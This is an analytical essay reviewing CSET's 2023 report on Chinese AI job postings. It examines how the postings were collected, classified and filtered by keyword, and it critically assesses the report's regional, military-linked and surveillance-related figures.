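# CSET's 2023 report "Assessing China's AI Workforce"

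## What the report measures and how the job advertisements were counted

In November 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Assessing China's AI Workforce*, a study of where Chinese employers look for people to do technical work in artificial intelligence. Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise (2023) took 58,229 job advertisements that were live on Chinese job boards in 2021 and mapped them by region and city. They also counted how many came from the Chinese military or universities tied to it, and how many mentioned surveillance technology. They wrote for American policymakers, who they believe need to know where the demand for such workers comes from as well as how many graduates China trains.

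Georgetown University established CSET in January 2019, within its Walsh School of Foreign Service, to study how emerging technologies affect security. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as the centre's largest donor. The centre does not campaign for particular policies. Of the three authors, Dahlia Peterson worked on Chinese surveillance technology, Ngor Luong on Chinese AI investment, and Jacob Feldgoise on chip supply chains, export controls and technical talent.

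*China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson et al., 2022) describes how CSET and AMPLYFI, a British machine learning company, compiled 6.8 million Chinese job advertisements and sorted them by occupation. Peterson and Feldgoise were also among its six authors. The 2023 report uses a small part of the same dataset and leaves most of the detail on collection to the 2022 report.

### Advertised demand and the size of a workforce

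"Assessing China's AI Workforce" counts 58,229 postings, each a single online job advertisement. A posting records that an employer wanted to hire, or at least advertised as if it did. Despite the report's title, the figure is not an estimate of how many people in China work on AI. It is also not a count of hires, since one posting may lead to no hire, one, or several. The number of postings also depends on turnover, so a small workforce whose members often change jobs could produce more advertisements than a large one whose members seldom do.

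Job advertisements can overstate or understate hiring. Some firms advertise posts that do not exist in order to collect résumés, or advertise when they have already picked the candidate, while others hire without advertising, according to *Job Postings Aren’t Jobs*, an article on the news site Workshift. The article cites a finding by Steven Davis and colleagues that American establishments reporting no vacancies at the end of a month made more than 40 percent of all hires in the following month. Advertising online is also cheap, so firms can keep a vacancy open for a long time while they wait for the ideal applicant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring Job Openings in the U.S. Labor Market* (2024).

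Economists use job advertisements mostly because they lack better data. Job openings measure employers' unmet demand for workers, the counterpart to unemployment. In the United States, a monthly government survey counts these openings. Elsewhere, such surveys are often missing, or too coarse or infrequent to answer a question about one kind of skill, so researchers use online advertisements as a second-best source, according to Fabo and Mýtna Kureková (2022) in *Methodological issues related to the use of online labour market data*. They also found that many studies take the data at face value and don't address its main weakness, that online advertisements are not a representative sample of all jobs.

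Gehlhaus and colleagues found only highly aggregated employment figures in the Chinese government's yearbook and no official statistics on the supply of AI talent. The other sources were scattered reports from ministries, universities, companies and the press. A dataset of several million job advertisements is a real improvement on these, as long as readers remember that it counts advertisements rather than workers.

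### From web pages to 6.8 million postings

AMPLYFI used crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, to collect advertisements from four job boards: 51Job, Liepin, CJOL and the Chinese version of LinkedIn. The team also considered ChinaHR, Zhaopin, Zhipin and Lagou, but left them out because they had put up defences against scraping. Gehlhaus and colleagues thought these defences were partly a response to stricter privacy rules, which Beijing's municipal labour authority imposed in May 2021 after a large data breach. Even on the four boards it used, AMPLYFI downloaded only a fraction of each day's advertisements to avoid triggering the sites' countermeasures. The aim was a representative sample of the advertisements on those boards, but neither report explains how AMPLYFI chose which ones to download.

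The crawlers collected 10.1 million postings, many of them duplicates. Crawlers often reach the same advertisement by several routes, or return after the employer has edited it, and each time the web address has a different ending. AMPLYFI removed the endings to leave an identifier unique to each posting, and where two identifiers matched, it kept the longest version of the text. This removed 3.3 million duplicates and left 6,808,298 postings. Because the procedure compares addresses rather than text, an advertisement that an employer took down and reposted as new would presumably be counted twice. The procedure also compares addresses only within one board. AMPLYFI checked separately for advertisements that appeared on more than one board and found none, though the samples from three of the boards were so small that there was little overlap to find. Gehlhaus and colleagues acknowledge that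 some duplicates may remain.

### Sorting the postings by occupation

To classify the postings, CSET used a broad definition of the "AI workforce" that covers people who work on AI and people who could do so with a little training. An earlier CSET study had picked 54 such occupations from the US government's standard list and put them into four groups. Technical Team 1 contains mainly computing occupations close to AI work, such as computer scientist, software developer and database administrator. Technical Team 2 contains mainly engineering and other technical occupations from which people could move into AI with minimal training, such as electrical engineer, web developer and IT support. The Product Team includes product managers and compliance officers, and the Commercial Team includes sales engineers and purchasing agents. Everything else falls into a fifth class, "not AI".

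AMPLYFI trained a classifier to sort the 6.8 million advertisements. Six hired annotators labelled about 5,500 postings by hand, using guidelines that they and CSET developed by working through their disagreements. AMPLYFI used about 4,800 of these postings to train the classifier and about 650 to check it during development. CSET staff separately labelled 485 postings for the final test. The classifier was an adapted version of BERT-base-Chinese, an open-source model that had already learned general patterns of written Chinese from a large body of text. It computes the probability that a posting belongs to each of five classes and assigns the posting to the most probable one.

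AMPLYFI favoured precision over recall in its classifier, accepting more missed postings in order to have fewer wrong labels. *Precision* is the share of postings with a given label that deserve it, and *recall* is the share of postings deserving the label that get it. One of the scores AMPLYFI used to compare versions of the classifier, F0.5, combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*), which gives precision more weight. For example, a hypothetical classifier with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 has an F0.5 score of 0.82, while one with the two values swapped has a score of 0.64. Both would get 0.72 on the ordinary F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally.

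This choice affects the totals. The true number of technical postings equals the number labeled technical multiplied by precision and divided by recall. With a hypothetical precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6, the true number would be one and a half times the published one. CSET has not published the real values in either report. Gehlhaus and colleagues write only that the classifier labeled few non-technical postings as technical, that it missed some technical postings, and that it did worse on the Product and Commercial Teams, where the human annotators had also disagreed most. The published totals for technical postings are therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

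The labels may also contain some errors, because CSET's staff worked mainly from English translations and had to draw fine distinctions between occupations. For example, they counted mechanical engineers as Technical Team 2 but excluded civil engineers.

The classifier put about 2.1 million postings, 31 percent of the total, into one of the four groups. This figure is the most open to misuse because it includes jobs such as network administrators who never work with machine learning models. Gehlhaus and colleagues say it overstates the number of jobs that actively involve AI work. The two technical teams together accounted for about 955,000 postings.

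### The keyword filter

The technical postings were for jobs that could involve AI. To find those that probably do, CSET searched the postings' titles and descriptions for a list of AI terms and kept every posting with at least one match. The 2023 report calls the resulting 58,229 "AI postings". They make up about 6 percent of the technical postings and less than 1 percent of the whole dataset.

| Stage | Postings | Technical Team 1 | Technical Team 2 |
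|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from four boards | 10.1 million | – | – |
| After removal of duplicates | 6,808,298 | – | – |
| In a technical team | 955,432 | 364,358 | 591,074 |
| With at least one AI keyword | 58,229 | 36,198 | 22,031 |

As a hypothetical example of how the filters work together, a maker of packaging machines in Suzhou advertises on 51Job for an electrical engineer to wire control cabinets, fit a robot arm (机器人, "robot") to a packing line, and set up the operator's touch screen (人机界面, "human-machine interface"). The posting happens to be in the fraction that AMPLYFI downloads. It would not have entered the dataset if the firm had advertised only on Zhaopin. The crawler reaches the posting twice, once through a search page and once through the firm's own page, and AMPLYFI keeps the longer copy.

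The classifier then gives the advertisement a probability of, say, 0.70 for Technical Team 2, 0.25 for "not AI" and 0.05 for the other three classes combined, which puts it in Technical Team 2. In the last step, the search finds 机器人 and 人机, both of which are on CSET's list, although one match would have been enough. The advertisement is now one of the 58,229 and counts towards the totals for Suzhou and Jiangsu province, even though nothing in it concerns machine learning. It counts once even if the firm hires four engineers through it.

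CSET has not published a check of how many postings it wrongly counted as AI jobs, but its word list and counts suggest that some robotics postings may be among them. "Robotics" appears in 7,762 AI postings from Technical Team 1 and 12,352 from Technical Team 2. Together these make up roughly the 34 percent of all AI postings that "Assessing China's AI Workforce" reports. In Technical Team 2, the share is 56 percent. The Chinese term behind the English label is mostly 机器人, the everyday word for a robot, and many factory jobs involve installing or maintaining robots that follow fixed programs.

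The term 人机, which CSET translates as "human-machine", is even less specific. It matches the ordinary name for a control panel, as in the Suzhou case. Because written Chinese has no spaces between words, a plain text search will also find it inside 无人机, "drone". It accounts for another 5,483 postings in Technical Team 2. The terms most people would associate with AI are rarer there, with "machine learning" appearing in 433 postings and "deep learning" in 312. The other eight terms in the published top ten together cover at most 3,683 of the 22,031 postings, about a sixth.

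In Technical Team 1, 17 percent of the postings with an AI keyword required a graduate degree, against 4 percent of all the team's postings, so the keyword filter picked out a visibly different set of jobs. In Technical Team 2, Gehlhaus and colleagues found that postings with a keyword had much the same education requirements as postings in general, and the equivalent of an associate's degree was enough for about 40 percent of them. Many of these may therefore have been ordinary engineering and technician jobs near robots, although real robotics work also employs technicians. A reader who needs a set of postings more likely to be AI jobs would do better to use the 36,198 from Technical Team 1 than the full 58,229, though even there "robotics" and "human machine" are among the ten most common terms.

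The list can also miss AI jobs. It has no entry for recommendation systems, and its Chinese term for "autonomous" (自主性) is not the one Chinese writers normally use for self-driving cars (自动驾驶), so an advertisement for an engineer in either field qualifies only if it contains another listed term. The list also has no term for large language models, which is unsurprising for data from 2021 but matters when applying the figures to the present market.

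### Limits of the dataset as a whole

About 95 percent of the 6.8 million postings came from 51Job. The 2022 report gives this figure, while the 2023 report notes only that one board is strongly represented. Gehlhaus and colleagues see this as an advantage because 51Job is a leading site for technical jobs, a claim they base on its size and a website's ranking of job search apps. They conclude that the sample allows some generalisation about technical talent. But they also say the share is so high partly because some boards blocked crawlers better than others. It therefore reflects what AMPLYFI could download as well as where employers advertise, which affects the regional map in particular. Because the sample was not designed to represent all Chinese postings, CSET advised against most direct comparisons with American ones. Neither report breaks down the 58,229 AI postings by board.

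Few of the postings were for senior jobs. Nearly 80 percent of all postings asked for five years of experience or less, and only about 800 of the AI postings in Technical Team 1 mentioned a PhD. Gehlhaus and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that there are more junior vacancies, but they also suggest that employers may find experienced people through referrals, recruiting firms and personal connections. If so, readers can learn a good deal from the dataset about the market for early-career programmers and engineers, but very little about the competition for leading researchers.

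Peterson and colleagues label their tables "Spring 2021", which is when AMPLYFI collected the postings, but employers had put them up at any time between September 2016 and July 2021. All were still live when the crawler found them, so an advertisement from 2018 that nobody had taken down counts as much as one posted a week before collection. For this reason, Gehlhaus and colleagues made no claims specific to 2021. The dataset is a single snapshot, so it also cannot show whether demand was rising or falling.

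There are few outside checks on the advertisements. Gehlhaus and colleagues compared advertised salaries for Technical Team 1 with official Chinese pay statistics for similar sectors and found them close. This gives some reassurance that the advertisements are realistic, but it does not test whether the mix of occupations is right. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD paper, compared advertisements gathered by the data company Lightcast with official vacancy figures in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two matched considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. Neither CSET report contains an equivalent comparison by occupation for China, although the selection of AI postings depends entirely on occupation.

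### Discrepancies in the published numbers

Some of the published figures disagree, though most of the differences are trivial. The 2023 report gives the total once as 58,228 and everywhere else as 58,229, which matches the sum of the two technical teams. It gives the collection period as April to July 2021, but the detailed account in the 2022 report gives a February start. AMPLYFI (2023) announced the study with a figure of almost 10 million unique postings for its jobs dataset. That is close to CSET's count before duplicates were removed, though AMPLYFI may have meant a larger collection.

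The keyword list in the 2022 report has 25 terms. The 2023 list has the same 25 and three more, "speech recognition", "feature extract" and "unmanned", yet both reports give the same counts, 36,198 and 22,031. Adding a search term can only raise a count or leave it unchanged. Either every posting with one of the new terms also contained an old one, which seems unlikely across tens of thousands of advertisements, or one of the printed lists is not the one used to produce the counts.

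The 2022 report's keyword counts for Technical Team 2 also contain an arithmetic error. The report gives 21,603 as the number of different postings that contain at least one of the top ten terms, but the counts for the ten terms add up to only 21,518. A total that counts each posting once cannot exceed that sum. The discrepancy of 85 postings is too small to affect the dominance of "robotics", but the counts for individual terms are best treated as approximate.

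## How to read the regional and city figures

Peterson and colleagues found that three regions account for 78 percent of the AI postings: the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai has 41 percent, the Pearl River Delta in the south has 29 percent, and the area formed by Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei province has 9 percent. These shares add up to 79 because of rounding. Inland China has far fewer postings. Sichuan and Chongqing together have 5 percent, and Hubei has 4 percent, mostly because of its capital, Wuhan.

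The region names are slightly misleading. CSET's Yangtze River Delta covers Shanghai and all of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces. Its Pearl River Delta includes Hong Kong and Macau, but only two AI postings came from Hong Kong and none from Macau, so nearly all of the region's 29 percent comes from Guangdong province. In the north, Beijing has 4,527 postings, which leaves at most about 1,000 for Tianjin and Hebei.

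CSET took each job's location from the posting's location field, or from the text if the field was empty. It could not determine a location for 1,509 postings. The published percentages appear to include these in the total, and leaving them out would raise the three regions' share to about 80 percent.

The postings come from 248 cities, but 71 percent of them are from ten cities. In order, these are Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing, Guangzhou, Suzhou, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Dongguan. Peterson and colleagues list Suzhou fifth in a note but sixth in their main text.

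### Suzhou and Dongguan

Suzhou, an industrial city west of Shanghai, has 3,793 AI job postings, or 6.5 percent of the total. Peterson and colleagues single it out because it placed only 18th, with 8 points out of 100, in a 2022 Chinese ranking of cities' AI competitiveness. The ranking, *China's New Generation AI Technology Industry Region Competitiveness Evaluation Index*, comes from a think tank affiliated with Nankai University. It covers factors such as companies' capacity to innovate, academic strength, access to capital and government responsiveness, but not demand for workers.

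Robotics postings probably explain part of the gap. The keyword "robotics", which also matches ordinary factory jobs, appears in 51 percent of Suzhou's AI postings, compared with 34 percent nationally. Without those postings, Suzhou would have about 1,860, just under 5 percent of the remaining national total. That is still a lot for a city in 18th place, so robotics is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

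A city's rank also depends on the index. Another ranking, the China City AI Development Index Report for 2022–2023, put Suzhou sixth among more than 300 cities, according to JSChina's *Suzhou hosts 2023 Global AI Product and Application Expo* (2023). It was based on scale, vitality, technological innovation, funding and policy support. It was released at a trade fair in Suzhou, which is a reason for some caution, but Suzhou is not much of an anomaly if one index ranks it sixth and another 18th.

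More recent data also point to manufacturing. In the first five months of 2026, Suzhou tied for first place nationally in graduate jobs in high-end equipment and smart manufacturing on the job board Zhaopin, according to 上观新闻's *AI最热，智造不冷，新质产业人才需求图谱来了* (2026). CSET's figure is best read as a sign that Suzhou's employers wanted many technical workers for automated industry. It is not good evidence that the city is a major centre of AI research.

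Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, ranks tenth in AI job postings but is outside the Nankai index's top 20. It may be a similar case, but CSET does not give the share of its postings that mention robotics.

### Postings and AI degree programmes

Peterson and colleagues also compared the postings in each province with the number of universities offering an undergraduate major in AI. Between 2019 and 2021, China's Ministry of Education approved 345 universities to offer this new standardised major, and the number had reached 440 by 2022. The report compares provinces by rank on each measure, but dividing each province's postings by its number of AI programmes makes the differences easier to see.

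| Province or municipality | AI postings | AI degree programmes | Postings per programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | 8,519 | 32 | 266 |
| Beijing | 4,527 | 30 | 151 |
| Shandong | 1,048 | 33 | 32 |
| Henan | 392 | 24 | 16 |

The national average is about 130 to 170 postings per programme, depending on which year's programme count one uses. Peterson and colleagues describe supply and demand as matching in both Jiangsu and Beijing because both rank near the top on each measure. But Beijing has about the average number of postings per programme, while Jiangsu has far more. Shandong has the most programmes of any province but ranks ninth in postings. Peterson and colleagues suggest that graduates there and in Henan may struggle to find suitable work nearby and leave for one of the three big regions.

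That is plausible, but the number of programmes is a weak proxy for the number of graduates. A university counts once whether it admits 30 students a year or 300. Timing is a bigger problem, because a Chinese bachelor's degree normally takes four years. Students who entered the first programmes in 2019 would have graduated in 2023, two years after AMPLYFI collected the postings, so these programmes could have supplied hardly any workers for the jobs in the dataset.

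Employers also hire people with degrees in computer science, software engineering or automation, and many of the jobs in Technical Team 2 required only an associate's degree. Graduates also move. In a survey that Peterson and colleagues cite, 78 percent of AI professionals intended to work in one of the three big regions. (This happens to equal the regions' share of postings, but the two figures are unrelated.)

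Recent evidence on whether China has too few AI workers or too many is mixed. In December 2025 the job-hunting platform Maimai reported that applicants for AI jobs had come to outnumber openings, according to Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025). But Zhaopin, another platform, counted 2.62 openings for every AI engineer looking for work in the first half of 2026, as 张 and 应 reported in *AI发展迈上快车道 上半年相关招聘职位同比增长超10%* (2026). Both findings can be true, because Maimai looked at AI jobs in general and Zhaopin at one occupation, and each platform counts only its own users. Both figures are national, so they do not show whether Henan has a surplus or Jiangsu a shortage.

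### Concentration of AI jobs or of online advertising

The three regions could have a large share of AI postings for reasons unrelated to AI. Many people live there, and employers in big cities advertise more online.

Peterson and colleagues write that they found similar results when they adjusted for population, but they don't give the adjusted figures. A rough check using China's 2020 census supports their claim. Beijing has about 207 AI postings per million residents and Jiangsu 101, while Shandong has 10 and Henan 4. The adjustment does change the order, since Beijing has about half as many postings as Jiangsu but twice as many per resident.

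Adjusting for population does not correct for differences in where employers advertise online. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, examined 752.6 million advertisements for jobs of every kind, which employers placed on China's five leading recruitment platforms between 2022 and 2026. The top two of six tiers of cities had 54.8 percent of the advertisements but only 20.0 percent of employment in the 2020 census. Their share of advertisements was thus 2.7 times their share of employment, even without a search for AI keywords. The mix of industries probably explains some of this gap. Information and software companies had 13.0 percent of the advertisements and 1.7 percent of employment, while agriculture had a fifth of employment and almost no advertisements.

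AI postings look more concentrated than online job advertisements in general. Ten cities have 71 percent of CSET's AI postings, while the top two tiers of cities, a larger group, have 54.8 percent of all advertisements in the study by Chen and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the datasets cover different years and job boards.

CSET's data would allow a better test, which is to divide each region's share of the AI postings by its share of all 6.8 million postings. Economists call this ratio a location quotient. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI jobs are as common among the region's postings as among the country's. If the Yangtze River Delta hypothetically had 35 percent of all postings, its 41 percent of AI postings would give a ratio of 1.17, a fairly modest specialisation. If it had 20 percent, the ratio would be about 2. The 2023 report does not give these ratios, so readers cannot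 tell how much of the regional pattern is specific to AI.

*Artificial Intelligence Industry Talent Development Report (2019-2020)* (2020) found even greater concentration, with the same three regions accounting for 89 percent of national demand for AI talent. Its lead author is the MIIT Talent Exchange Center, part of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Peterson and colleagues call this result similar to their own. The figures are similar for the three regions, but the rest of the country has 11 percent of demand in the ministry's report and about 20 percent of the CSET postings with a known location. The two sources therefore give quite different pictures of demand in inland China.

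### Whether the dataset understates Beijing

Nearly all of CSET's postings come from 51Job, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. The dataset leaves out Zhaopin, Lagou and Zhipin (also known as BOSS Zhipin), which have theirs in Beijing. All four boards are national, so the location of their headquarters is weak evidence of regional bias, but a board may well have more customers in its home city. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai leads nation in post-Spring Festival job openings* (2026) reports that Shanghai had the most new openings of any city in 51Job's data for the weeks after that year's festival. This is consistent with a bias towards Shanghai, but it could equally reflect the size of the city's economy.

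The leading city for AI jobs varies by recruitment platform. Shanghai came first on Liepin in the first half of 2026, according to 张's *北上深杭贡献近七成AI行业岗位需求 深圳排名第三* (2026). Beijing came first on Zhaopin, according to 张 and 应, and on Maimai, according to 赵's *脉脉报告揭AI人才争夺战* (2026).

| Data | Period | Jobs counted | Leading cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, mostly from 51Job | 2021 | Technical jobs with an AI keyword | Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing (7.8%) |
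| Liepin | January–June 2026 | New jobs in the AI industry | Shanghai (19.0%), Beijing, Shenzhen |
| Zhaopin | January–June 2026 | Jobs in the AI industry | Beijing (9.3%) |
| Maimai | January–July 2026 | New AI jobs in internet and other "new economy" industries | Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen |

CSET ranks Beijing third, which may be too low, at least partly because of the job boards it sampled. It used data from 51Job and Liepin, where Shanghai leads, but not from Zhaopin or Maimai, where Beijing leads. Beijing also came first among regions in the Nankai competitiveness index, according to China Daily's *Anhui among top 10 regions in China with AI competitiveness* (2022).

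It is harder to say by how much. Beijing has 9.3 percent of the jobs on Zhaopin, only slightly more than its 7.8 percent in CSET's data. That is enough to rank first because Zhaopin's jobs are more spread out, with the four largest cities sharing about 25 percent. Zhaopin also counts all kinds of jobs at AI companies, including sales and human resources. Mechanical engineers make up 6.8 percent of these jobs and AI engineers 6.1 percent, according to 凤凰网科技's *智联：上半年AI行业招聘企业数同比增24.8% 职位数同比增10.6%* (2026). The Liepin figures should also be read with some caution. They put the combined share of demand in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou at nearly 70 percent. Shanghai ranks first with 19 percent, so this total is possible only if Hangzhou, in fourth, has more than 10 percent.

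The gap between north and south is probably less reliable than the overall concentration. In CSET's data, the Pearl River Delta has about three times as many AI postings as Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei. But 上观新闻 reported that in Zhaopin's data on graduate jobs in eight advanced industries, the two regions have almost equal shares, at 13.5 and 13.7 percent. Those industries extend well beyond AI, so the figures do not refute CSET's, but the regional order can look quite different on another job board.

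Researchers can depend less on any one job board by combining several. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (Chen, Sun and Yuan, 2026) used 14 million advertisements by Chinese listed firms from Zhaopin, 51Job and Liepin to study skill requirements. A map of AI jobs based on pooled data like this would be a better check on Beijing's position than any single platform's ranking.

### The regional pattern in 2026

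A July 2026 report on AI talent by 51Job found that the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macau and nine cities in Guangdong) together had nearly 70 percent of national demand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Artificial Intelligence Job Boom with Rising Salaries and Strict Experience Requirements* (2026). CSET's figures for the Yangtze and Pearl River Deltas also add up to 70 percent. The 2026 figure is best treated as provisional because it comes second-hand from a trade news site.

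51Job also defines AI jobs differently from CSET. Algorithm engineers account for more than half of the AI jobs in its report, according to 第一财经日报's *AI热招岗位平均月薪3.4万元* (2026). More than 40 percent of the jobs require at least a master's degree, and 60 percent require five to ten years of experience. CSET's postings were much more junior, and few required a graduate degree.

The share of jobs in the east and south is similar in a set dominated by algorithm engineers and in one with many robotics jobs, so CSET's robotics keyword probably did not create the pattern. But both figures rely on 51Job, and both will be too high if the job board has unusually many customers around Shanghai and in Guangdong.

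Some cities outside the top group appear to be gaining ground, according to Maimai's data. 赵 reported that, among the ten cities with the most new AI jobs, those jobs grew fastest in Hefei, Chengdu and Suzhou. New AI jobs in Suzhou rose by 1,068 percent in a year, against 789 percent for the platform as a whole, which implies that Suzhou's share grew by almost a third. A city's share is a safer measure than its raw number of advertisements, because Chen and colleagues found that growth in the raw number partly reflects wider coverage of the platforms.

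## How to read the military and surveillance figures

Peterson and colleagues searched the 58,229 AI job postings for two groups that concern American security officials. They found 81 postings from the Chinese military or universities tied to it, and 2,877 that mention surveillance technology. They identified the first group by employer, but the count leaves out most military employers. They identified the second by wording, so it probably includes many jobs that have nothing to do with state surveillance.

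### The 81 military-linked postings

The military count includes only AI job postings from units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and from 13 defense-affiliated universities. Peterson and colleagues took these universities from the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, as of the end of 2022.

Seven of the 13 are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", public universities whose core mission is to support military research and the arms industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises them through its defence agency. They are Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology in Beijing, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University in the north-east, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics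 and the Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The other six include the PLA's own National University of Defense Technology, but also Sichuan University and Tianjin University, which teach a wide range of civilian subjects.

The search looked for these names in each posting's employer field, including short forms such as 成电 for the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. Some short forms are also common Chinese phrases, so the search also returned private companies. Peterson and colleagues checked every employer by hand and removed 117 false matches. If all of those were AI postings, about 59 percent of the original matches were wrong. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the 81 postings came from the employers named. The check could not recover postings that the search missed, for instance because an institute advertised under an unfamiliar name.

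Only two of the 81 postings came from a PLA unit, the 60th Research Institute of the Joint Staff Department in Nanjing, which develops drones, small jet engines and combat training simulators. It wanted one engineer to write image processing algorithms for detection and tracking, and another to design aircraft structures for drones. The second job is closer to aircraft engineering than to AI. CSET grouped three postings from the National University of Defense Technology with the universities, so the PLA's total could equally be five.

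The other 79 came from nine universities, led by Beihang with 30, the Harbin Institute of Technology with 15 and the Beijing Institute of Technology with 13. Four universities had none, including the two Seven Sons universities in Nanjing.

### Why Fujian comes first

Main campuses advertised only six of the 79 university jobs. The rest were at satellite institutes, many of which the universities had set up with local governments in other provinces. Peterson and colleagues think local governments want these partnerships because they attract AI talent.

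Fujian, on the south-east coast, unexpectedly leads the map with 24 postings, followed by Yunnan with 14, Sichuan with 11, and Zhejiang and Jiangxi with 10 each. All of Fujian's postings came from two institutes. The Harbin Institute of Technology's manufacturing institute in Quanzhou, a joint venture with the provincial government, advertised 15 jobs. The Beijing Institute of Technology's academy in Putian, a joint venture with the city, advertised nine.

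Little in the postings suggests that Fujian's first place is a sign of military preparation, although the province faces Taiwan. Their most common AI keyword was "robotics", and the Putian academy's stated purpose is to train engineers and build up the province's AI, big data and industrial internet sectors. Removing the Quanzhou institute alone would drop Fujian to fifth.

Yunnan's second place depends on a single employer, Beihang's Yunnan Innovation Research Institute in Kunming. Beihang is in Beijing, but none of the 30 jobs it advertised were there. Fourteen were in Kunming and the rest were in Nanchang, Ningbo and Hangzhou. Half of the Kunming jobs were at a research centre for intelligent unmanned systems. The institute wanted hardware engineers, and programmers to work on flight control, image processing and ground stations. Most jobs at the centre required only a bachelor's degree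 in automation or computing, and experience programming drones was a plus. An assistant researcher in drone design needed a doctorate.

The Kunming jobs are among the more plausibly military ones, though civilian drones need the same skills. Others look civilian, such as the Beijing Institute of Technology's opening for a self-driving algorithm engineer at its automotive institute in Shenzhen, and the seven lecturer jobs among the 79 university postings. The count therefore shows who the employers are but is weak evidence of whether the work is military.

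### Why 81 cannot measure military demand

The 81 postings are 0.14 percent of all AI postings, but this is not a reliable estimate of the Chinese military's share of AI jobs. Peterson and colleagues warn that the number is too low to reflect the sector's demand. They think the PLA probably recruits mainly through specialist job boards, university job fairs, industry events and internal channels.

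The filter also left out China's state-owned arms makers, which is a large gap. If the state aircraft maker AVIC had advertised on 51Job for a machine learning engineer to work on a combat drone, the advertisement could have counted as an AI posting but not as a military one. Peterson and colleagues cite earlier research that found three quarters of the graduates recruited by state-owned arms companies had studied at the Seven Sons. The universities thus train many of these companies' engineers, but the count includes only the universities' own vacancies.

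### The 2,877 surveillance postings

For the surveillance count, Peterson and colleagues searched each posting's title and description and did not consider the employer. They counted a posting if it contained at least one AI keyword and at least one surveillance keyword. They found 2,877 such postings, about 5 percent of all AI postings. Four of these are also among the 81 military-linked postings.

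| Surveillance keyword | Postings | Share of the 2,877 | Also an AI keyword? | Example of a commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | 1,057 | 37% | Yes | Unlocking a phone |
| Feature extraction | 887 | 31% | In the 2023 list only | Finding defects in factory products |
| Speech recognition | 708 | 25% | In the 2023 list only | Voice assistants |
| Sentiment analysis | 297 | 10% | Yes | Sorting customer reviews |
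| Safe Cities | 44 | 2% | No | None (a state programme) |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some postings contain several keywords.

A posting can meet both conditions with a single phrase, because "facial recognition" and "sentiment analysis" are on both lists. For example, a technical posting from a company that makes office door locks would qualify if it mentioned facial recognition once. "Feature extraction" and "speech recognition" would each meet both conditions too if CSET used the longer AI keyword list in the 2023 report rather than the list in the 2022 report.

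Most of the terms also have ordinary commercial uses. The most general is feature extraction, a routine step in many kinds of machine learning that turns raw data, such as an image or a recording, into measurements a program can compare. Without this keyword, the total would be about 2,000 postings, or somewhat more if some of the postings that mention it also contain another surveillance keyword.

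Peterson and colleagues write that most of the techniques are "dual-use", and say they are not claiming that the employers or the people they hire are necessarily involved in state surveillance. Of the 2,877 postings, 58 (2 percent) name a national surveillance programme: 44 mention Safe Cities (which dates from 2003), 12 Sharp Eyes and two Skynet. These 58 are the strongest evidence of a link to the state, but they are not a full count, because a company can work on such a programme without naming it in an advertisement.

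About 85 percent of the surveillance postings are in Technical Team 1, compared with 62 percent of all AI postings, so the surveillance count is less affected by the common problem of including engineering and technician jobs near factory robots.

### How far the keyword check goes

CSET has withheld the exact list of surveillance keywords because the subject is sensitive. Peterson and colleagues name the techniques and programmes they searched for, but not the Chinese terms, so other researchers cannot repeat the search.

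CSET tested its list of surveillance keywords by reading a random sample of 20 job postings for each one. It dropped the keywords whose results were unrelated to surveillance, which were "pattern recognition", "biometric" and "data fusion". It does not explain what made a posting related to surveillance, or how many of the 20 had to be related for a keyword to stay. It is hard to see why CSET kept "feature extraction" but dropped "pattern recognition", since both describe general techniques.

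A sample of 20 postings per keyword is also small. Even if all 20 were correct, the keyword's error rate could be as high as about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, because at that rate a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.86 to the power of 20). For facial recognition, that would be almost 150 wrong postings. The check was good enough to catch a useless keyword, but it cannot establish that the total is accurate.

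A safe description of the 2,877 is "AI postings that mention techniques or programmes associated with surveillance". "Surveillance jobs" is too strong.

### A map that mostly follows AI jobs

Guangdong has the most surveillance postings (957), followed by Shanghai (481), Jiangsu (289), Beijing (263) and Zhejiang (208). All five are in the three regional clusters that dominate AI postings overall. A location quotient, which here is the ratio of a place's share of surveillance postings to its share of all AI postings, can show whether surveillance work is unusually common there.

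| | Surveillance postings | Share of 2,877 | AI postings | Share of 58,229 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 263 | 9.1% | 4,527 | 7.8% | 1.2 |
| Jiangsu | 289 | 10.0% | 8,519 | 14.6% | 0.7 |

Jiangsu has more surveillance postings than Beijing, but fewer relative to its total AI postings. Beijing has about 40 more than its AI total would predict, and Jiangsu has about 130 fewer. Manufacturing may partly explain Jiangsu's low ratio. Robotics postings, which are especially common in Suzhou, raise its AI total but add little to its surveillance total.

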